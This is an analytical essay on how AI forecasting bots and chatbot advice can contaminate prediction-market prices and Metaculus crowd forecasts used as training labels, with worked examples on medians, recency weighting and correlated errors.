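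The argument works only if traders act on the chance to profit from correcting the price. On Manifold, the stake behind each push was at most $2, and the expected profit from reversing it was even smaller, which is little reward for an hour of research. Traders there also had no particular reason to expect random pushes. The experiments therefore don't refute Hanson and Oprea's argument. Rasooly and Rozzi also measured whether prices returned, not whether they became more accurate. But the results are evidence against relying on the argument in small markets.

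Informed traders are also scarce. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that Bossaerts and colleagues found that, in real markets that use Hanson's rule, informed traders were a small minority of participants. Markets with some informed traders produced better forecasts than markets with none.

The argument applies less well to a forecasting bot than to a deliberate manipulator. Traders who assume that a bot has good information may follow it instead of betting against it, which in Rasooly and Rozzi's model means a higher learning rate. They would often be right to follow it, since some bots forecast well, but doing so also preserves the bot's mistakes in the price.

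### Thin markets and distant questions

Informed traders can make little money in most markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) counts about 1.3 million markets on Polymarket up to April 2026, with $28.6 billion of trading in total, or an average of about $22,000 each. The typical market has much less, because the top 1% of Polymarket's events account for 64% of the money traded (*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, 2026).

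Large markets can recover quickly. In data that Nechepurenko cites, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory jumped 11 points during the June 2024 presidential debate, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it started. However, that jump followed news, and the price also rose 11 points after the assassination attempt in July and stayed there. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a deliberate push of a given size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and traders might assume that anyone betting so much money must know something.

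Distant questions are also a problem, because a trader who corrects a price may have to leave her money in the market for decades. Suppose a contract pays out only in 2050, about 23 years from now, and the true probability is 40%. If the trader could safely earn 3% a year elsewhere, her money would roughly double there by 2050. A No contract will be worth 60 cents on average, so it is worth buying today only at about 30 cents or less, when the Yes price is at least about 70%. A Yes contract will be worth 40 cents on average, so it is worth buying only at about 20 cents or less.

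At any market price between 20% and 70%, then, buying a contract and holding it until 2050 pays less than the safe investment. The bot's push from 40% to 50% is well inside this range, so even a trader who knows the exact probability and doesn't mind risk has no financial reason to correct it.

A platform could narrow the range by paying interest on the money people have staked. A trader could also narrow it by buying No contracts now and selling them next month, if she expects the price to fall by then. But her profit would depend on what other traders come to think, and they have the same weak incentive to correct the price as she does.

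The bot's own money is locked up as well. Its contracts pay 16.2 units on average in 2050, which is worth about 8.2 today when discounted at 3% a year, so the push costs about 10 units rather than 2.0. Manipulating a distant question therefore costs more than the simple example suggests. But the bot's owner pays only once, and the price recovers only if somebody else is willing to lose money correcting it.

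No experiment has directly tested how long a push to the price lasts on very long-run markets. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms, though they acknowledged that these "may be relatively easy to manipulate". Their 60-day results therefore come from questions on which a trader could expect to be paid within about two years. A push could plausibly last longer on a question about 2050.

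### Bots that trade without a forecast

Many trading bots do little or no forecasting. An arbitrage bot looks for inconsistent prices. If a Yes contract costs 48 cents and a No contract on the same question costs 49 cents, it buys both for 97 cents and receives a dollar whatever happens. Researchers estimated that such trades earned almost $40 million on Polymarket in a year, DL News reported.

Other bots rely on speed. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes high-frequency traders that buy after an event but before its market officially closes, while the price has not fully adjusted. Market-making bots post offers to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small difference between the two prices.

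Other bots trade on a language model's forecast. Such a bot reads about an event, estimates its probability, and buys if the price is below that estimate. *Insider Risks* reports a surge in bots of this kind, which use news and market signals to forecast outcomes. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes one way to build them, using language models that can search the web, choose contracts and place trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. These are the bots whose AI forecasts can influence the market price used as a label.

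An arbitrage bot can spread that forecast to another market without making any forecast itself. Suppose a forecasting bot raises a price on Polymarket to 50 cents while the same contract on Kalshi stays at 40. An arbitrage bot can buy Yes on Kalshi for 40 cents and No on Polymarket for 50, paying 90 cents for a pair that returns $1 whatever the outcome. Its purchases pull Polymarket's price down and push Kalshi's up. If the forecasting bot's price was too high, the error on Polymarket shrinks, but part of it spreads to Kalshi, even if no forecasting bot ever traded there.

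### How much of the trading is automated?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so outsiders can look for accounts that behave like programs. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, did this for September 2025 to August 2026 in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026). It counted an account as automated if it had placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About 0.5% of accounts met this test. They made 63% of all trades, but these were mostly small and accounted for only 28% of the money traded.

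A different test gives a much higher figure. The Bloomberg report *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino) used a definition by Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor, that labels an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active, or has made 1,000 trades in total. By that definition, bots were 5% of accounts and made 75% of the trading volume, according to PYMNTS's summary. The data began in early 2025 and the report appeared in April 2026, so a person who made two or three trades a day throughout could count as a bot. Bitquery's test probably undercounts bots, because it misses any program that pauses or trades slowly.

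Both counts cover only Polymarket. For Kalshi's 2024 election markets, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 93% of the volume came from people or programs that made more than 100 trades each. These traders could as easily be committed human gamblers as bots. For Manifold, Rasooly and Rozzi say that bots do "a large portion" of the trading, mostly to exploit pricing errors, but they give no figure.

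The share of trading that follows a language model's forecast is unknown on all three platforms. None of these sources measures it, and the public record of a program that trades all night looks the same whether it runs a language model or a few lines of arithmetic.

Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasting is not yet the main activity of Polymarket's bots. Della Vedova found that the bots made money by entering markets earlier and at better prices, while ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes his finding as bots behaving more like market makers than like traders with a view on the event. These results are for bots as a group, however, and there could still be a few good forecasters among thousands of market makers.

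Bots also account for a smaller share of trading on questions that take longer to settle, where developers most need a substitute for the outcome. In Bitquery's data, automated accounts made 55% of trades by value in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% more than a week before. In markets that had not yet settled when the data ended, their share was 22%. "More than a week" includes both elections a month away and events years away, so the share for the most distant questions could be quite different.

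A bot's share of trading doesn't measure its influence weight, w. A market maker that buys at 40 cents and sells at 41 all day adds a lot of volume but barely moves the price. A forecasting bot that makes one purchase in a quiet market adds almost no volume, yet the effects of Rasooly and Rozzi's single trades were still visible two months later. To estimate w, a researcher would have to know what the price would have been without the bot's trades, and that can't be worked out from a count of trades.

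### Markets made up of AI agents

If forecasting bots become common, the traders who might correct a bot's mistake will increasingly be other bots. Galanis tested how well language models trade with one another in 1,772 small markets that used Hanson's rule. Each market had three AI traders, who each received private clues about a Yes-or-No question. The clues together determined the answer, so the traders could find it by inferring what the others knew from their trades.

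At the two easier levels of difficulty, the median market ended with a price of almost 1 for the correct answer. The price was 0.73 at the third level and 0.50, no better than a coin toss, at the hardest. The hardest level was based on a puzzle in which people can see whether others have dirty faces but must infer from the others' behavior whether their own face is dirty. People also tend to fail when this kind of reasoning takes more than two steps.

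In some markets, the price of the false answer was near 1. More capable models had fewer of these failures but made little difference to the typical market. Letting the agents exchange messages or trade for more rounds had no measurable effect on accuracy. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what had worked in the earlier ones, but this didn't help either.

In April 2026 Galanis added 576 markets with stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Markets with these models reached the correct answer more often at the three easier levels, but not at the hardest. At the hardest level, markets that would otherwise have been confidently wrong tended to stay near 0.50. This makes their prices better labels, because an error of 50 points does less damage than one of nearly 100.

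Galanis also started the markets at different prices (0.30, 0.50 or 0.70), partly to see whether a manipulated price would mislead the agents. On average, the starting price had no detectable effect on the final price, so the agents usually corrected a bad starting price. It did affect the final price at the hardest level. AI traders may therefore correct one another's errors well when they have clear evidence but poorly when the evidence is hard to interpret, as it usually is for an event decades away. Galanis also gave each agent its own clues, whereas bots on a real market may all have read the same news.

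## How AI forecasts reach human forecasters and platform averages

A bot needs money to move a market price, but it can post a forecast on Metaculus for free. Its effect on the crowd forecast depends on how many other forecasts there are, how much they disagree and how old they are.

A person can also read an AI forecast and post a similar number. Metaculus can exclude every bot account with one setting, but it cannot remove a chatbot's influence from a person's forecast.

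### How far can a few bots move a median?

Metaculus calls its published median the Community Prediction, and designed it to respond to large changes in opinion without being very sensitive to outliers.

Suppose nine people forecast 20%, 25%, 30% and so on up to 60%. The median is the fifth of these, 40%. Four bots then forecast 70% each, and the median becomes the seventh of 13 forecasts, 50%. If the bots had forecast 99%, the median would still be 50%, because their forecasts would still be the four highest. The mean would have risen from 40% to 49% with the bots at 70%, and to 58% with the bots at 99%.

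A median therefore limits the effect of extreme forecasts, but enough bots giving the same forecast can still determine it. With ten bots and nine people, the median would be the bots' number, even if that was 99%. The bots' effect also depends on how much the people disagree. If all nine had forecast 40%, the four bots wouldn't have moved the median.

This makes the influence weight, w, hard to estimate. When 4 of the 13 forecasters are bots at 70%, the median moves 10 points across a gap of 30, so w is a third. When the same 4 bots are at 99%, the median still moves 10 points, but the gap is 59, so w is about a sixth.

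The example counts every forecast equally, but Metaculus gives recent ones more weight. It takes each forecaster's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. Among 13 forecasts, the oldest has a weight of 2.7 and the newest 36.8. If the four bots posted last, they have 57% of the total weight, and the weighted median is their shared forecast, whether that is 70% or 99%. If they posted first, they have 9% of the weight.

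Recency matters even more on a question with many old forecasts. By the same formula, the newest 30 forecasts out of 501 have just over half the weight. A bot can stay among the newest by updating its forecast every morning, but people have little reason to return daily to a question about 2050. If Metaculus counted bots on such a question, about 30 that agreed with one another could set the Community Prediction, as long as few people updated their forecasts.

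Many bots use the same language models, so their forecasts could easily agree. Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after the spring 2026 bot tournament. Excluding Metaculus' own bots, all ten of the highest-placed respondents had used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the same OpenAI series, and nine had used GPT-5.4.

In the same tournament, the median forecast became less accurate when it included too many weak forecasters. Metaculus calculated medians for different numbers of bots, adding them in order of how well they had done on a separate set of questions. Medians of the top two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone. Accuracy began to fall beyond ten bots, and the median of all 173 was clearly worse.

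### Does Metaculus count its bots?

In October 2025, Metaculus' help page still described excluding bots as the default. Questions that count them show "Include Bots" in the sidebar.

A month earlier, lsabor (2025), a contributor to Metaculus' software, had proposed reversing the default for new questions. Existing questions, such as the one about a nuclear detonation by 2050, would have kept their settings. One colleague wrote that the change might start on 1 January, and another asked to wait for the product team's approval. The discussion then moved to a private channel, so the public record doesn't show what the default is in 2026. Anyone collecting Metaculus forecasts as labels would need to check the setting on each question.

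The proposal also shows that bot makers had already been testing their programs on open questions outside the bot tournaments. A colleague warned that Metaculus would have to remove those practice forecasts if it applied the change to all open questions. The colleague also wanted Metaculus to replace its automatically written questions about whether a Community Prediction would rise before making the change, or else decide to let bots forecast a number that bots had helped to set.

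Metaculus' tools used the setting to identify questions in its AI benchmarking tournament. The combined forecasts on those questions therefore included bots. A developer who downloaded every combined forecast without checking the setting could end up training a model partly on other models' answers.

Bots can enter several kinds of tournament, which Metaculus (2026) described when it announced its summer season.

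| Tournament | Questions | Prizes for bots |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal bot tournament | 300 to 500, some taken from the main site | $50,000 in total |
| MiniBench | About 60 every two weeks, written automatically | $1,000 per round |
| Market Pulse | Groups of numeric questions, with forecasts updated throughout | Eligible for a share of $7,500 |
| Metaculus Cup | Diverse questions, in the site's most popular tournament for people | None |

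Metaculus's seasonal bot tournament gives people little chance to copy a bot. In spring 2026, Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts from the professional forecasters answering the same questions, and the professionals' forecasts from the bots. That season's rules also required bots to post a comment explaining each forecast. In 2024, Metaculus kept such comments private until the question closed, so nobody could use them to change a forecast.

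In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people compete on the same questions, so excluding bots matters more there. This requires knowing which accounts are bots. According to Metaculus, bot makers create a separate bot account through their settings page and the program posts through it, which makes registered bots easy to filter out. But a program that posts through an ordinary account looks like a person, and its owner has a financial reason not to register it, because bots can't win prizes in most competitions.

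### How good are the bots?

People have more reason to follow a bot that forecasts better than they do. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of that size is like the bots giving the actual outcome a 79% chance and the professionals giving it 80%. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points, like 65% against 80%. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

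On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. A good result in one tournament can involve luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the recent Cups were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

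Most people don't have these specialized systems, but ordinary chatbots may be nearly as useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasters. If so, a typical Metaculus user who asks a chatbot for a probability often gets a better forecast than her own.

These results cover only events a few months away. A forecaster who has learned to trust a chatbot on short-term questions may still trust it on long-term ones, where neither has a track record.

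### What happens when people see other estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested whether a crowd stays accurate when people see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy.

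Between rounds, some students saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and some saw neither. When students saw either one, their answers became more similar, but their group's collective estimate did not become noticeably more accurate. The correct answer was also more likely to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. The students also became more confident.

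Participants in the experiment estimated facts rather than future events, and the estimates they saw came from fellow students who knew little more than they did. An AI forecast could give the crowd good information it lacked. Still, the experiment shows why agreement is a poor sign of accuracy once people have seen one another's answers or the same outside answer.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't have too much influence on later ones. Forecasters can still get AI forecasts from other sources during that time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system returned 7% after five minutes. A Metaculus forecaster could get an estimate like this before seeing anyone else's forecast,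 and many forecasters could start from the same estimate.

### Experiments with AI assistants

The most direct experiment on forecasting with a chatbot is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues. They asked 991 people to forecast six questions and randomly assigned each person one of three AI assistants, which they could consult while forecasting.

Two of the assistants used GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time. The researchers instructed one to follow the methods of superforecasters. They designed the other to give poor advice by being overconfident and neglecting base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). The control group used a third assistant, a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts and did not explicitly discuss predictions.

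People with a GPT-4-Turbo assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than the control group, and a deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as a good one. One unusual question strongly affected this comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers made that calculation after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

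The poor assistant may have helped because it could still supply useful facts, because arguing with it made people think harder, or because its forecasts were better than what some participants would have guessed. However, an improvement in people's forecasts doesn't show that they ignored an assistant's bad advice.

Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the assistants made people's forecasts more alike, which could make the crowd less accurate even if each person improved. They found no consistent evidence that forecasts became more alike, but the experiment's six questions may be too few to detect such an effect. The control group also had an AI assistant, so the experiment compared different kinds of AI help rather than people with and without AI.

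Forecasts can also stay quite varied while all moving in the same direction. Suppose the nine people from the earlier example each move a quarter of the way toward an AI forecast of 70%. Their forecasts now run from 32.5% to 62.5%, which still looks like a wide range. But the median has risen from 40% to 47.5%, and if the AI is wrong, part of its error is now in all nine forecasts.

### How far do people move toward AI advice?

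To measure the influence of AI advice on one person, researchers can record her forecast before and after she sees it. The weight she gives the advice is then

weight = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast).

If a forecaster starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and revises to 47.5%, she has moved 7.5 of the 30 percentage points toward the AI forecast, so she gives it a weight of a quarter. If everyone in a crowd sees the same advice and gives it the same weight, as in the example above, that weight is also the influence weight w of the crowd label. The experiment with GPT-4-Turbo doesn't provide this measure, because people could consult their assistant from the start.

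In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore compared people's estimates before and after they received advice. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. The exception was professionals who regularly made forecasts, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

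Both findings may apply to a site like Metaculus, where casual users may follow an AI forecast too readily and experienced forecasters may give it too little weight. But the experiments predate modern chatbots, which give reasons and answer objections, and experienced forecasters have since seen bots compete successfully against them. Experienced forecasters, at least, could now be giving AI forecasts considerably more weight than they did in the experiments.

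With a median, the effect depends on which people follow the advice. Suppose four of the nine people replace their own forecasts with the AI's 70%. The median stays at 40% if those four had the highest forecasts, but rises to 60% if they had the lowest. Four extra bots at 70% moved the median only to 50% (without recency weights), because all nine people's own forecasts still counted, whereas copying the AI removes some of them.

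### How forecasters use AI in practice

*Tetlock Among the Machines* states that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Its author writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Few serious forecasters are likely to ignore a tool like this, though the evidence here is one experienced forecaster's account, not a survey, and he has a commercial connection to the field.

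AI can influence the crowd's forecast even when people use it only for research and don't copy its probability. If a hundred people ask chatbots for the main facts about a possible war, they may all read the same five facts and miss a sixth. Their forecasts could then share an error even though each person chose her own probability.

Some websites show AI probabilities directly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists forecasts by three AI companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Visitors can also search the AI systems' reasons. Anyone planning to forecast one of these questions on Metaculus can look up three AI answers first. This is useful to readers, but it also means that a crowd of forecasters could more easily converge on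 the published numbers.

People can also carry AI forecasts into prediction markets without running a trading bot. Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers use the company's forecasts when making trading decisions. He thought this was probably already having a small impact on financial markets. Shevlane has an interest in making his product sound influential, so his claim of a small impact is more credible than a claim of a large one would have been. If a customer buys a Polymarket contract by hand because of a Mantic forecast, a count of automated accounts will miss the AI's influence on the trade.

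### Why human accounts are harder to filter

Metaculus (2025) allows people to use AI tools in its competitions as long as their final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding. A ban would deprive people of a good source of information and would be hard to enforce. But the rule doesn't require a person's forecast to be independent of the AI's.

On the question about colds, a forecaster might read the system's answer of 7%, check its reasons, find them convincing and post 7%. She has made her own decision and followed the rule. Metaculus records her account, the time and the number. The record would be the same if she had worked out 7% without help, or if she had first thought 20% and lowered it after reading the AI's answer. Leaving out bots doesn't remove her forecast in any of these cases.

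Metaculus could ask forecasters whether they had used AI, but it would not learn from a yes how much the AI had changed their forecasts. A forecaster may not know what she would have predicted without it, especially if she consulted it before forming a view. Someone who answered no could still have been influenced indirectly. She might have read a comment by someone who had used a chatbot, or followed a Community Prediction already shifted by forecasters who had used chatbots.

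Metaculus has stricter rules for bots than for human forecasters. Under the 2024 rules, a bot's owner could not let their own forecast on a question influence the bot's, and no human could take part in producing the bot's forecast. Metaculus tried to keep human judgment about each question out of the bots' answers, which makes sense for a test of what bots can do alone, but it lets AI judgment influence the human forecasts.

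The 2024 rules allowed bots to use public forecasts, including those on Metaculus, so even bots were not fully separate from the crowd. When a bot and the Community Prediction agree, the timing of their forecasts can sometimes rule out copying. Timing can't rule it out when people consulted a chatbot privately, because Metaculus has no record of the chatbot's answers or when people received them.

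## What a crowd label loses when AI forecasts are part of it

A crowd forecast used as a label to correct a model has to be right where the model is wrong. A forecast that is accurate overall may not meet this requirement, so it may still matter if a developer can't tell which human forecasts drew on a chatbot.

### How AI forecasts can improve a crowd

AI forecasts can make a crowd more accurate, partly because many of them are good. AI assistants improved people's forecasts by about a quarter in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the median of 12 language models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people. That comparison covered only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two.

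An AI forecast can improve the crowd's forecast even if it is less accurate, provided it makes different mistakes. If the crowd is 10 points too high on a question and the AI is 6 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weak forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the group's can improve the group's forecast more than a strong one who duplicates the others.

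Averaging people's estimates can greatly reduce error. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, analyzed 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things such as temperatures and prices. The average of all the estimates had an error 37% smaller than the typical person's. The reduction was smaller for professional economists' forecasts, at 21%, perhaps because economists study the same data and tend to miss in the same direction.

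Suppose that a human crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 (10 percentage points), and so do an AI's. An error here is the difference between a forecast and the event's true probability. The two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the crowd and the AI have a slight tendency to be wrong in the same direction. If a crowd label gives them equal weight, the variance of its error is

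0.5²·0.10² + 0.5²·0.10² + 2·0.5·0.5·0.2·0.10² = 0.006

and its standard deviation is 0.077. The blend is more accurate than either forecast alone, and someone who only wants to know how likely a war is should prefer it.

AI advice can make a crowd's average forecast less accurate even when it makes each person's forecast more accurate. Suppose 100 people make forecasts with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging cancels most of these errors, so the standard deviation of the crowd's error is only 0.02. Now each person moves a quarter of the way toward the same AI forecast, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation of each person's error falls to 0.15, but the crowd's rises to 0.029, because everyone now shares a quarter of the AI's error and averaging can't remove it.

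Real forecasters read the same news and already share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the crowd's typical error would be 0.091 without AI advice and 0.073 with the same advice as before. AI advice is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy in a large crowd whose members had been thinking independently.

### Why a more accurate label can correct the model less

Half of the AI's error is now part of the blended label. The covariance between the label's error and the AI's is 0.5·0.2·0.10² + 0.5·0.10², or 0.006, so their correlation is

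0.006 / (√0.006 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

With human forecasts alone, it was 0.2. When the AI's forecast is too high, the blended label is usually too high as well, so the AI's error looks smaller than it is. The table shows how this depends on the influence weight, w.

| Influence weight, w | Standard deviation of label's error | Correlation with AI's error | AI's mean squared distance from label |
|---|---|---|---|
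| 0 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.084 | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.084 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |

The AI's real mean squared error is 0.010 in every row. The measured error is somewhat higher when the labels are human forecasts, because people make errors too. It is only 40% of the real error when the labels are the equal blend. Labels with a w of 0.25 and 0.75 are equally accurate, so a developer can't tell from a label's accuracy how independent it is of the AI.

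This can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival model is more accurate, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.2 with both the crowd's and the first model's. Lower scores are better. Scored against human forecasts, the rival gets 0.0132 and the first model 0.0160, so the developer would correctly choose the rival. Scored against the equal blend, the rival gets 0.0092 and the first model 0.0040, so the developer would choose the less accurate model.

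For training, the blend has something in its favor. A model that learned to reproduce its labels exactly would have a typical error of 0.077 with the blend and 0.10 with human forecasts. After a single round of training, the blend would therefore give the better model. (The next section covers repeated rounds.) But a developer who has separate human forecasts can calculate the blend herself, whereas recovering the human forecast from a blend requires knowing w. If the label is q and the AI forecast is f, the human forecast is

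(q − w·f) / (1 − w)

In the earlier example of a 25% label and a 40% AI forecast, a developer who doesn't know w can only tell that people's own forecast was between 0% and 25%.

Experiments outside forecasting, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, give some evidence that independence matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that the stronger model copies some of the weaker one's errors, though it can still become more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the stronger model improved less when the two models already made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the models. Independence therefore seems to matter in addition to accuracy, though much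 less than it appeared to before the adjustment.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The AI forecasts in a crowd label may not come from the model the developer is training. If people consulted ChatGPT, their forecasts could still correct Claude's mistakes, provided ChatGPT doesn't make the same ones.

Spiro (2026) tested this in the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint* with three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model saw the title and background of 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and gave a probability for each. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, much worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. All three also overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

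For each question, Spiro calculated a model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from its forecast. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Some questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Excluding the 154 questions that all three models got right with near certainty changed the mean only slightly, to 0.78.

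Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because a random outcome affects everyone's error in the same way. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and one forecaster says 25% while another says 35%. If the event happens, their errors are −0.75 and −0.65, and if it doesn't, they are +0.25 and +0.35. The two errors have the same sign either way, even though the forecasters misjudged the probability in opposite directions.

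The effect is large. For events with a 30% chance, the variance of the outcome is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If two forecasters misjudge such events independently, with a standard deviation of 0.10, their errors against the outcome have a correlation of

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

That is higher than the correlation between any two of the models, although these forecasters share no misjudgments at all.

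Spiro takes the human range of error correlations from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, but doesn't explain how they calculated it. Their 2012 draft used laboratory estimates and economic forecasts, and compared each with the actual number rather than with a 0 or a 1. If the human range comes from similar data, it lacks the extra correlation that yes-or-no outcomes create. The claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's would then compare errors on yes-or-no questions with errors on numerical estimates.

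The preprint's own figures allow a rough correction. The variance of a model's errors averages about 0.162, which is its Brier score minus the square of its average error. Suppose that random outcomes account for 0.084 of this, the same as the crowd's Brier score. Even if the models' misjudgments were unrelated, their errors would then have a correlation of about 0.52. Taking this randomness out of the reported 0.77 leaves

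(0.77 × 0.162 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) ≈ 0.52

as the correlation between the misjudgments themselves. The right figure could be higher, because part of the crowd's Brier score reflects the crowd's own misjudgments. It could also be lower, because the models saw no recent news and so found the outcomes less predictable than the crowd did. At 0.52, three models are worth about 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77 (Spiro gives 1.3).

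The shared lean toward Yes is better evidence of common mistakes, since random outcomes largely cancel out over 568 questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that many leading ones make highly correlated forecasts on questions from Metaculus' bot tournaments. Good forecasters should agree to some extent, so this doesn't prove shared errors. But xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its share to the best combinations because its forecasts were less like the others', which suggests that the others' errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A label influenced by one company's model is therefore probably not fully independent of another company's model.

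### Did the Metaculus crowd move toward AI forecasts?

Spiro also looked for AI influence on people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.

The crowd had moved slightly in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007). But people and models could both have been moving toward the truth. To separate the two explanations, Spiro fitted a regression:

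change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

If the crowd started at 20% and the models' forecast was 60%, the last term predicts that the crowd would move 0.023 × 40, or 0.9 percentage points, toward the models. The 0.023 coefficient wasn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.36), while the coefficient for movement toward the outcome clearly was.

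The last coefficient is close to the influence weight, w, because it measures how much the crowd closed the gap between its forecasts and the models'. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models' forecasts resembled what people were seeing at the time, an average w above about 7% is unlikely for this period.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the reported standard error of 0.025 implies about 1,300.

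The timing is a bigger limitation. The second reading came two months after ChatGPT's launch and before GPT-4's release, when a forecaster had little to gain from asking a chatbot for a probability. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about 2026, when bots are nearly as accurate as the Metaculus crowd.

The study also used forecasts that models made in 2025, not the answers ChatGPT was giving in early 2023. If the two differed, the regression could have missed real influence. But the later models may have learned about that winter's events in training. The crowd could then have moved toward their forecasts by following the news, which would make the influence look larger than it was.

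In a third study, Spiro compared the models' average error in each of five subjects with the crowd's, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The table gives the errors in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the forecasts were too high.

| Subject | Questions before / after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
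| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the crowd's pattern and the models' fell from 0.87 to −0.28, when it should have risen if people had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data and are more likely to reinforce people's errors than to introduce new ones. This would be a problem for crowd labels, because people's forecasts would share some of the model's errors even when w is 0.

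There is too little data to support that conclusion. With six health questions, chance alone could easily shift the crowd's average error by 12 points. The change in correlation was not significant either (p = 0.92). The outcomes may also have created the early similarity. The preprint gives one figure per subject for the models. If that figure covers both periods, most of its questions are also in the "before" column, and the same surprising outcomes would push both averages in the same direction. The "after" column would have far fewer outcomes in common with the models' figure.

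### Do AI traders make prices less informative?

A crowd label is most useful to a model when it contains information the model couldn't have worked out itself. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, studies how AI affects this kind of information in market prices. In the paper, one investor visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. Both may trade profitably and raise the price, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public.

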